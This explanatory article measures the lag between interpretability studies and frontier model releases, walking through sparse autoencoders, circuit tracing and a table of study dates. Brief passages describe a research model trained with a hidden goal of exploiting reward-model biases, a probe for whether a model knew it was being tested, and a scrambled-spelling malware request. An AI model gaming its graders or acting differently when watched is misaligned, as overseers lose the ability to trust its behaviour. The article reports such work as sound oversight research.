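# The lag between interpretability research and frontier model releases

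## What interpretability tools are and why each model needs its own

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model computes internally. Developers create a language model by training a network on large amounts of text, which produces an enormous collection of numbers called weights. No one designs how these weights work together, so interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards how they produce an answer. They would most like to do this for frontier models, the most capable models at a given date.

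Interpretability research takes time, and developers release new models quickly. On 27 March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published one of the field's most widely read studies, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, arrives at some of its answers. A month earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it presented on its product page (Anthropic, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*) as its most intelligent model to date. On 6 July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced a long study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the previous September. Anthropic had released several newer models by then. Much of this lag comes from how the tools work.

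### Activations and features

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence from its training text. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, so they have to examine the model's internal computation.

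A language model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Before the first layer, this list encodes little more than the token at that position. After the last layer, multiplying the list by a fixed matrix gives a score for each possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces while the model processes text. If the model reasons in two steps, its activations should represent Texas at some point between reading "Dallas" and producing "Austin".

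Early researchers hoped to find one neuron for each concept, such as Texas, but found instead that concepts share neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simple example: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. This sharing, called superposition, lets a network represent far more concepts than it has neurons. The working hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers that the model adds in a larger or smaller amount. A feature is a pattern of this kind that appears to stand for one concept or function, though the label researchers give it may be wrong. A feature labelled "God", for example, may turn out to respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

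The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a model's activations. Training one requires no labelled examples, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) pointed out when the method was new. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

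An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions, each in proportion to its strength:

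$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

Training adjusts all the $W$ and $b$ values to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\| \,\right]$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, with $\lambda$ setting its weight. The penalty pushes the SAE to find patterns that recur and to use few of them at a time, when it could otherwise rebuild each activation from thousands of meaningless patterns at once. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, so the features missed up to 35%.

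In an invented example, a tiny model's residual stream holds only two numbers, and an SAE has three features: "Texas" in the direction (0.6, 0.8), "capital" in the direction (0.8, −0.6) and "California" in the direction (−1, 0). The encoder and decoder use the same directions, and all the $b$ values are zero. Near the end of the Dallas prompt, the activation is (2.6, 1.8). The encoder multiplies it by each direction and gets 3 for Texas, 1 for capital and −2.6 for California, which ReLU sets to zero. The two original numbers had no meaning on their own, but the feature values show that the activation represents Texas and, more weakly, capital. The decoder adds three parts Texas to one part capital and gets (2.6, 1.8) back exactly.

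### Transcoders and circuit tracing

An SAE can show that Texas is present at some layer, but it can't show how Dallas led to Texas. Inside a layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes the information at each position. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed the transcoder to trace circuits. It has the same encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features can therefore replace the MLP's neurons, and researchers can calculate how strongly one feature influences another.

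Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, took this one step further with the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a sum over everything that the features $a$ at this and earlier layers have written:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

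A concept that matters at ten layers can then be one feature with an output to each layer, whereas separate transcoders might each require their own copy. Below, "feature dictionary" means any trained SAE, transcoder or CLT.

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with the CLT and call the result a replacement model. It is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the version with their largest CLT matched the original's most likely next token on half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they add back the CLT's errors, hold the attention patterns fixed, and draw an attribution graph, in which points represent active features and arrows show their effects on one another. This procedure is called circuit tracing.

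For the Dallas prompt, the graph shows Dallas features driving Texas features, which combine with "capital" features to drive features for saying "Austin". It also shows a shortcut alongside this path. Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues then tested the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step is real, at least for this prompt and this model.

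### Why a dictionary fits only one model

The Sacramento experiment works only because the researchers know which direction represents California in Claude 3.5 Haiku. That direction is a list of coordinates that has meaning only in that model's internal space.

Pretraining starts from random weights, and the choice of axes is close to arbitrary. *ARO* (2026) shows mathematically that the residual stream of a transformer, the design behind current language models, can be rotated by a matrix $R$ without changing the model's output for any input. Every matrix that writes to the stream has $R$ applied to it, and every matrix that reads from the stream has $R$ undone. The rotations cancel if the same $R$ applies from the first layer to the last and the model uses a common type of normalisation that rotation does not disturb. The output is then exactly the same, although almost every number inside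 the model has changed. The symmetry is less perfect in practice. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that some preferred axes emerge during training, which researchers attribute to Adam, a widely used training algorithm.

In the two-number example, suppose a second model, trained from a different random start, computes the same thing with its space turned by 90 degrees. Its activation on the Dallas prompt is (−1.8, 2.6). It too answers "Austin". The old dictionary makes a mess of it:

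| Feature | Direction in the dictionary | Strength in the old model | Strength in the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Capital | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.0 | 0 |
| California | (−1, 0) | 0 | 1.8 |

A researcher who trusted the right-hand column would conclude that the new model was mostly representing California. The rebuilt activation, (−1.2, 0.8), is also far from the real one. Rotating the new model's activations back by 90 degrees would fix both errors.

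McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found much the same in small but real networks. The test used nine copies of Pythia-70m, an open research model, each trained from a different random start. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than always predicting their average would. McCann then used one batch of activations to find the rotation that best aligned the two copies' activation spaces. After that rotation, the SAE explained nearly as much variance as it did on its original copy, with a gap of at most 0.025 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

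One of McCann's numbers is hard to reconcile with the rest. McCann reports that the decoder directions of the separately trained SAEs match closely even before any rotation, but a random rotation in 512 dimensions should leave them almost perpendicular. The failed reconstruction was measured directly and doesn't depend on that number, but this is a single-author result, and McCann lists replication at frontier scale as still open. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) reported a similar result for other kinds of network. When trained separately, they placed the same data points at roughly the same distances from one another but at different absolute coordinates.

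A new frontier model also differs from its predecessor in more than its random initialization. If its residual stream is wider, no rotation can align the two streams, and it will have learned things that the old model never represented. Less restrictive linear maps can connect models of different widths, and *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) reports partial results with them. Some of the old work may therefore carry over with effort, but an old dictionary won't work on a newly pretrained model without adaptation.

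The situation is easier when only the later stages of training change. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which post-training then shapes into an assistant. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so it mostly shifts an existing space, whereas a new pretraining run creates a new one. The 2026 workspace study compared a post-trained model with its own base model and found recognisable changes. For example, after post-training, reactions such as safety concerns showed up internally while the model was still reading the user's message. However, McCann also found rotations between successive checkpoints of a single training run, so further training can move the axes somewhat. Even so, whether a release comes from a new base model or from more post-training of an old one matters a great deal to interpretability researchers, and they can't tell which from the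 version number.

Labels transfer even less well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. In one case, SAEs trained on the open model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. This may matter less than the figure suggests, because *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that do recur carry most of the useful signal. But feature number 31,164,353 means "Golden Gate Bridge" in only one particular SAE, so a new dictionary needs new labels even if the model stays the same.

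### What counts as lag

Publication lag is the time from a model's public release to the publication of an interpretability study of it. Anyone can look it up. Tool lag is the time from the end of a model's training until a working interpretability tool exists for it, and outsiders can usually only bound it: the tool must have existed by the day the study appeared. It may have existed much earlier. Measured against the release date, tool lag can be zero or even negative. Before launching Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic had already run a probe on it, as Astral Codex Ten describes. (A probe is a simple classifier that detects one chosen property in the activations. This one looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested.)

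Researchers who have a tool also need to do a lot of work to understand what it shows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into breaking the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing whether the descriptions are right. A feature dictionary does the first step, but the other two are slow. Ameisen and colleagues write that an attribution graph often has hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows, even after researchers strip it down to its important parts. Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand, and got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This work has no natural end, and it makes up an unknown share of every publication lag.

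The common claim that interpretability is "a generation behind" is vague. If a generation is all the models under one main version number, the March 2025 study was not behind, because Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are both Claude 3 models. Version numbers also depend on marketing. Anthropic skipped "Claude 3.6" because users had already given that name to an update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2025, in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). Models with different names can also be closely related. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched together in June 2026, are one underlying model with different safeguards.

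Two simpler measures are the number of months since the studied model's release and the number of newer models the same developer has released since then, counting each underlying model once. The March 2025 study was five months and one model behind. The July 2026 study was nine months and at least eight models behind, if one includes Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. The model count can slightly overstate the lag for small models. Claude 3.5 Haiku was still Anthropic's current lightweight model when the March 2025 study of it appeared, and the newer release was a larger and more expensive product.

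The lag matters because safety claims are about the newest model. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it published new safety results for that model, which were the ones its customers needed. Earlier findings about the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku could support safety claims about Claude 3.7 Sonnet only to the extent that the two models shared the same mechanisms.

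## How old the studied models were when the papers came out

Researchers have no agreed list of major interpretability studies, so any measurement of the lag depends on which papers one counts. The table below covers twelve papers published from May 2024 to November 2026. Seven are from Anthropic, whose researchers usually name the commercial model they studied.

The release dates of the Claude models come from endoflife.date, which tracks software release and end-of-support dates. They agree with Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which lists the earliest date the company might retire each current model. For the recent models, that date is exactly one year after the release date on endoflife.date. The publication dates come from the papers and from RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the feed where Anthropic's interpretability team announces its work.

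### The studies

The 2024 studies showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could work on large commercial models. In May, Templeton and colleagues published features they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, less than three months after the model's release. In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, for which they trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, according to the website DeepScience. GPT-4 was 15 months old by then. Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, within two months of Gemma 2's release. However, Gemma is Google's family of smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download, and its frontier models are called Gemini.

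After the circuit-tracing study of March 2025, Anthropic's team published *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* in October 2025. It tested whether models can detect concepts that researchers have planted in their activations. Sohu Tech Products' *Do AI Models Really Have Introspective Awareness?* names Claude Opus 4 as one of the models that could sometimes do so. A month later, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) published a short note in *Circuits Updates* on how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles harmful multiple-choice questions. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* followed in April 2026 and used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presented a tool that translates activations into readable text, which the team had trained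 for three Claude models. The workspace study came out in July.

Google DeepMind released a second set of dictionaries, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which had come out that March. The two latest studies in the table are from Goodfire, an interpretability company that works largely on open-weight models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers can understand most individual neurons without a feature dictionary, based mainly on evidence from Qwen3-32B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) made a more detailed case using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in 2026.

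The table gives each lag in months and in the number of newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview. The last column counts only newer models in the same line. Anthropic's Claude lines are Haiku, the smallest, followed by Sonnet and Opus, and since June 2026 it has also sold Fable and Mythos above them. The last two columns are blank for Gemma and Qwen because their makers release whole families of sizes together, so the counts would not be comparable.

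| Study | Published | Model studied | Model released | Months | Newer models | Newer in same line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mar 2024 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gao and colleagues | Jun 2024 | GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma Scope | Aug 2024 | Gemma 2 | Jun 2024 | 1 | – | – |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Mar 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Oct 2024 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
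| *Emergent Introspective Awareness* | Oct 2025 | Claude Opus 4, among others | May 2025 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Goel and colleagues | Nov 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Oct 2024 | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Dec 2025 | Gemma 3 | Mar 2025 | 9 | – | – |
| *Emotion Concepts* | Apr 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | May 2026 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Oct 2024 | 18 | 11 | 1 |
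| (same study) | | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| (same study) | | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Workspace study | Jul 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (main model) | Sep 2025 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| (same study) | | Claude Opus 4.6 (some analyses) | Feb 2026 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Cammarata | Oct 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Apr 2025 | 18 | – | – |
| Tigges and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2026 | 10 at most | – | – |

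OpenAI's more recent work is missing because it doesn't fit this measure. For OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, researchers trained GPT-2-like language models of their own so that the circuits would be easier to read. Those models have no release date to count from. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) built on earlier work that compared a model before and after harmful fine-tuning (a short extra round of training). OpenAI damaged the model of interest on purpose, so its age doesn't matter much.

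### Two rows worked through

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published on 7 May 2026. The oldest of their three models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was released on 22 October 2024 and was 562 days old, or just over 18 months. The newest, Opus 4.6, was released on 5 February 2026 and was 91 days old, or about three months. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in those 91 days. Three months is the better figure for the paper's lag, since most of its case studies are about Opus 4.6.

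The lag is harder to state for the workspace study, which used more than one model. Anthropic published it on 6 July 2026, 280 days after releasing the study's default model, Sonnet 4.5, on 29 September 2025. Nine releases came in between: Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 with its twin Mythos 5, and Sonnet 5. The researchers checked their key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and ran some analyses on Opus 4.6. The lag falls to five months and six models if one counts from Opus 4.6. But nine months is the fairer figure, because the paper uses Sonnet 4.5 throughout and often doesn't test whether a particular result holds for a newer model.

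### Steady in months, growing in models

Measured from the newest model named in each row group, Anthropic's lags are 3, 5, 5, 13, 6, 3 and 5 months. Apart from the 13-month lag for the short note by Goel and colleagues, they stay between three and six months over more than two years, with no clear trend. Measuring from each paper's main model instead gives a slight rise, because the workspace study's lag goes from five months to nine. With so few papers, the choice of model for a single paper can create or remove a trend. The lag in months seems to have stayed roughly the same.

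The lag has grown a lot when measured in model releases. When the paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in March 2025, the model was five months old and there was one newer model. When the workspace study of Opus 4.6 came out in July 2026, that model was also five months old, but there were six newer models because Anthropic was releasing them much faster.

In 2025, Anthropic launched models on six separate days between 24 February and 24 November, averaging 55 days apart. Excluding Mythos Preview, it launched models on twelve days between 5 February and 9 November 2026, averaging 25 days apart. Launches have been especially frequent in the second half of 2026. Opus 5 came out on 24 July, Fable 5.1 on 1 September (Anthropic, *Release notes*, 2026), Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, Haiku 5.5 on 7 October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If a team had started studying Fable 5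 on its launch day and published exactly five months later, the paper would have come out on the same day as Fable 5.2, the seventh model released after Fable 5.

These averages mix products of different sizes, though, and a new Haiku doesn't replace an Opus. Within each line the pace is slower and varies widely:

| Line | Releases since October 2024 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 3.5 (22 Oct 2024), 4.5 (15 Oct 2025), 5.5 (7 Oct 2026) | 12 months |
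| Sonnet | 3.7 (24 Feb 2025), 4 (22 May 2025), 4.5 (29 Sep 2025), 4.6 (17 Feb 2026), 5 (30 Jun 2026), 5.5 (28 Sep 2026) | 4 months |
| Opus | 4 (22 May 2025), 4.1 (5 Aug 2025), 4.5 (24 Nov 2025), 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), 4.7 (16 Apr 2026), 4.8 (28 May 2026), 5 (24 Jul 2026), 5.5 (22 Sep 2026) | 2.3 months |
| Fable and Mythos | 5 (9 Jun 2026), 5.1 (1 Sep 2026), 5.2 (9 Nov 2026) | 2.5 months |

With a five-month lag, a study of a newly launched Haiku will usually describe the current Haiku, but the same study of an Opus will probably come out two versions late. Most of the growth in the model count therefore comes from releases in other lines. Within a single line, the lag has still grown from zero to one or two versions, and it is greatest for the larger and more capable models, which people worry about most.

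The Mythos preview is an extreme case because it was the recommended version for only about two months, which is shorter than the lag of any Anthropic study in the table. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 and deprecated it on 9 June, when Mythos 5 came out, although the preview kept working.

### Were the studied models really out of date?

A model may still be in wide use after newer models in its family come out. Claude 3.5 Haiku was still Anthropic's current lightweight model when Lindsey and colleagues published their study tracing its circuits. Anthropic deprecated the model on 19 December 2025 and kept it available on its platform until 19 February 2026, almost eleven months after the study. The complaint that interpretability researchers were describing an outdated model is therefore mostly wrong for March 2025.

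The concern about model age is stronger for the workspace study. When the paper appeared in July 2026, Sonnet 4.5 was still fully supported, but two newer Sonnets were already out. Anthropic retired it less than five months later, on 30 November. The model was in service for 14 months, nine of them before the paper appeared. One model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had been retired for eleven weeks when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their results on it. Their paper also covered two current models, so the retirement mattered little.

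When a model is retired, researchers lose access to it for ongoing and comparative studies, which Anthropic's deprecation page lists among the downsides. Outsiders never had the weights of these models, so they couldn't have repeated the internal measurements, but while a model is available they can test whether it behaves as a paper predicts. For Sonnet 4.5, they had less than five months to do that. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights, so its own team can presumably still study the retired models.

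Counting months or models doesn't measure the gap in capability between the studied model and the best one available. Claude 3.5 Haiku was never Anthropic's most capable model, even on its launch day, when the company also released an update of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet 4.5 was a middle-sized model. By the time of the workspace study, Anthropic had launched Fable 5, which it described as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available, and had named Opus 4.8 as the next best. Even a study of Sonnet 4.5 published on that model's launch day would have left Anthropic's largest models unexamined.

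The gap in size is wider for work on open-weight models. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied has 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), while Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* puts current frontier models above a trillion. To close that gap, Goodfire built infrastructure to run standard interpretability tools on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cammarata reports results for its successor, Kimi K3, that resemble those for Qwen3-32B. The details for Kimi K3 are due in a companion paper, so the published evidence is still mostly about much smaller models.

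### What publication dates hide

A paper comes out some time after its main findings, and occasionally one can see how long. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the workspace study, after several rounds of discussion in late May and early June 2026 with Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the study. The study was still changing then, partly in response to their questions. Anthropic therefore had a draft solid enough to show outsiders at least a month before publication. Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, two of the nine models in the study's count, came out between the end of May and 6 July, while the researchers were answering comments and finishing the text. That delay doesn't seem like a failure of interpretability, since the alternative was to publish without those comments.

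The publication lag also leaves out any time a developer's own researchers spent working on a model before its public release. Outsiders who study open-weight models normally can't start until release day. A five-month lag may therefore represent different amounts of work at Anthropic and Goodfire.

Unpublished work is a bigger problem if the table is used to measure what researchers can do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic used their tool to audit Opus 4.6 before the model's release. The table shows a three-month lag for Opus 4.6, but measured from the tool's first use on the model, the lag was zero or negative. The other papers may have similar unrecorded histories.

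Researchers also choose old models on purpose. Anthropic's team asks readers to treat informal updates like the note by Goel and colleagues as they would a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, so lengthy writing and review can't explain much of the 13-month lag. By November 2025 Anthropic had newer models in every line, including a newer Haiku. The team more likely chose Claude 3.5 Haiku because it already had tools for the model and knew it well. Goodfire published two studies within weeks of each other, one on a model about 18 months old and the other on a model at most ten months old. The company did not become that much faster in between, so the difference also suggests a deliberate choice of model.

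Outside researchers also find familiar models attractive. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a project in which Julius Kamp tested whether Gemma 3 27B can keep a concept in mind, or out of mind, on instruction. The model was about 16 months old, but Google DeepMind's dictionaries for it were ready to use. Kamp also used a natural language autoencoder, the kind of tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had presented less than three months before. When a project combines a very recent method with an old model, the model's age is a poor measure of how current the research is.

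The supply of ready-made tools for newer open models is improving. The interpretability site Neuronpedia now lists David Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and Alibaba has published its own set, Qwen-Scope. *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals* reports that the set covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Anthropic's team also uses open models to let others try its tools. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released an improved version of the workspace study's lens in *Circuits Updates*, with a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. Adding that demonstration to the table would show the age of a convenient public model, but not how quickly Anthropic can fit the lens to a new Claude.

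The published record may become less representative. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted substantially over the past year, away from the long-term aim of fully understanding a model's mechanisms and towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes finding out why Claude misbehaved in particular incidents. The results may appear in incident reports and system cards (the safety documents that developers publish with a new model), which a count of research papers would miss. If Anthropic publishes fewer long studies in 2027, or keeps using older models in them, the lag in a table like this could grow even while the team spends more time on the newest models.

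## Why circuit tracing was done on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic published its March 2025 circuit-tracing study as two papers. Ameisen and colleagues explained the method, and Lindsey and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither paper gives a timeline, but they describe the work in enough detail to show which stages were laborious and which a team would have to repeat for a newer model.

### Developing the method on a small model

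Ameisen and colleagues developed much of the method on an 18-layer research model that had only been pretrained. Experiments on this model took less compute. Its largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had 10 million features and was trained on about 3 billion tokens, while the largest one for Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion.

The team also compared graphs made with a CLT to graphs made with a separate transcoder for each layer. In one example, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the separate transcoders. Shorter paths leave a researcher with fewer links to interpret. The raw graphs were of little use on their own, so the team built an interactive interface for exploring them. Lindsey and colleagues count this interface among their most important contributions.

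Most of this work, including the interface, the training code and the rules for simplifying graphs, carries over to any later model, but some settings don't. For example, one sparsity penalty worked for CLTs of every size on the small model. On Haiku, the team had to raise the penalty for larger CLTs because otherwise too many features became active at once.

### Training a dictionary for Haiku

The team trained Haiku's CLT on activations saved from every layer as the model processed a large amount of text. Researchers must repeat this whole stage for each new base model, and the main resource it requires is computing power.

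Haiku's CLT was less accurate than the small model's, with a reconstruction error of 21.7% against 11.5%. This was despite having three times as many features and using more of them per token (235 on average, against 88). Larger models may therefore need disproportionately more features, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

The team also trained a new dictionary for a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained this model to exploit the biases of reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. The dictionary, a CLT with 10 million features, was trained only on pretraining text, which included invented documents about the graders' biases but no conversations. One of its features represented those biases and was active in all 100 conversations the team tried. So a dictionary can reveal something about a model's behaviour without being trained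 on examples of that behaviour.

### From a poem to a graph

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team expected Haiku to write most of the line without planning a rhyme and then find a suitable last word at the end. But it could also have chosen "rabbit" before starting the line.

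The researchers built a replacement model for the prompt being studied, adding back the cross-layer transcoder's errors as error terms. These terms make its output match Haiku's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

Error terms also appear in the attribution graph as nodes with outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a trace ends when it reaches one. In one test, Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

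The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the first feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between the two on this prompt. With the attention patterns held fixed, the arrows into a feature add up exactly to its input. The software finds them with one backward pass per feature, a calculation that runs from the feature back towards the prompt. The cost therefore grows in proportion to the number of active features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows.

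The software then removes the points that matter least to the answer. A point's direct arrow to the answer is a poor guide to its importance, because it may act mainly through other points. So the software ignores the arrows' signs and scales the arrows into each point to sum to 1. If $N$ is the matrix of scaled arrows, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

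Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planned "rabbit" feature supplies 10% of the direct input to the output "rabbit". It also supplies half the input to a "say rabbit" feature, which supplies 60% of the input to the output. Its total influence is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4, four times its direct share. Pruning by influence typically cuts the number of points tenfold and the number of arrows about 500-fold, but the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. These steps are all automatic, so more computing power speeds them up.

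### Reading the graph by hand

Researchers then label each remaining feature by reading the texts that activate it and checking which words it makes more likely. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. Next they merged features that had the same function on the prompt. They tried several ways to automate this, but none could produce all the groupings they needed, and they call the manual work labour-intensive.

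Researchers have to group features because dictionaries split concepts very finely. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Features also became more specific as the CLT got larger. Using more computing power on a dictionary leaves fewer gaps in the graph, but it can give researchers more features to group.

Feature labels can also be wrong. Addition is a rare case where the team could check a feature against every pair of numbers below 100, and they found numerous mistakes in labels based on text examples alone. One feature they thought represented sums ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Researchers have no such check for a feature about, say, refusing harmful requests.

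In the graph for the couplet, the important features were active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the rhyming sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features then contributed to the last word of the second line. This suggested that the model planned the rhyme in advance, contrary to what the team had expected.

### Testing the hypothesis on the real model

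To test whether Haiku plans ahead, the team suppressed its "rabbit" features at the line break, and Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". Inserting a "green" feature from another poem could also produce a line ending in "green". The same intervention had no effect at any other position.

The planned word also shaped the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features contributed to the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them changed that part of the line to suit "habit". The team then inserted "rabbit" and "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems. Haiku ended the line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases, though one published example for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

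This is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes, but much weaker evidence about how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether Haiku improvised the others or the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lacked the right features.

Running an intervention is quick, but a person has to decide what to change and what result would count against the hypothesis. The team finalized their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes the tests more convincing, but they usually tried a range of layers and used the one with the largest effect. In their more systematic checks, the graphs predicted effects reasonably well a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later.

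### How much work each result took

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher can often spot the key mechanism in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing can take longer. When Anthropic announced the study, it gave a similar estimate of a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

These times apply when the method works, but it gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. If a graph takes two hours to read and failures take as long as successes, each success takes about eight hours, plus testing. At two hours each, a hundred graphs would take one person about five weeks. The study has 27 authors, so reading graphs probably doesn't explain most of the five-month lag, unless the team read many hundreds of them. Developing the method, training the CLTs, building the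 interface and writing two very long papers must have taken much of the time, and more than 30 people commented on a draft. A similar study of a new model could skip much of this work.

Circuit tracing might also have to be used on longer prompts. Anthropic noted that modern models write chains of reasoning thousands of words long, and that tracing these would require a better method and perhaps help from AI in interpreting the results. Spending a few hours on tens of words is manageable for a rhyming couplet, but tracing a long reasoning chain would be impractical if the labour grew in proportion to its length.

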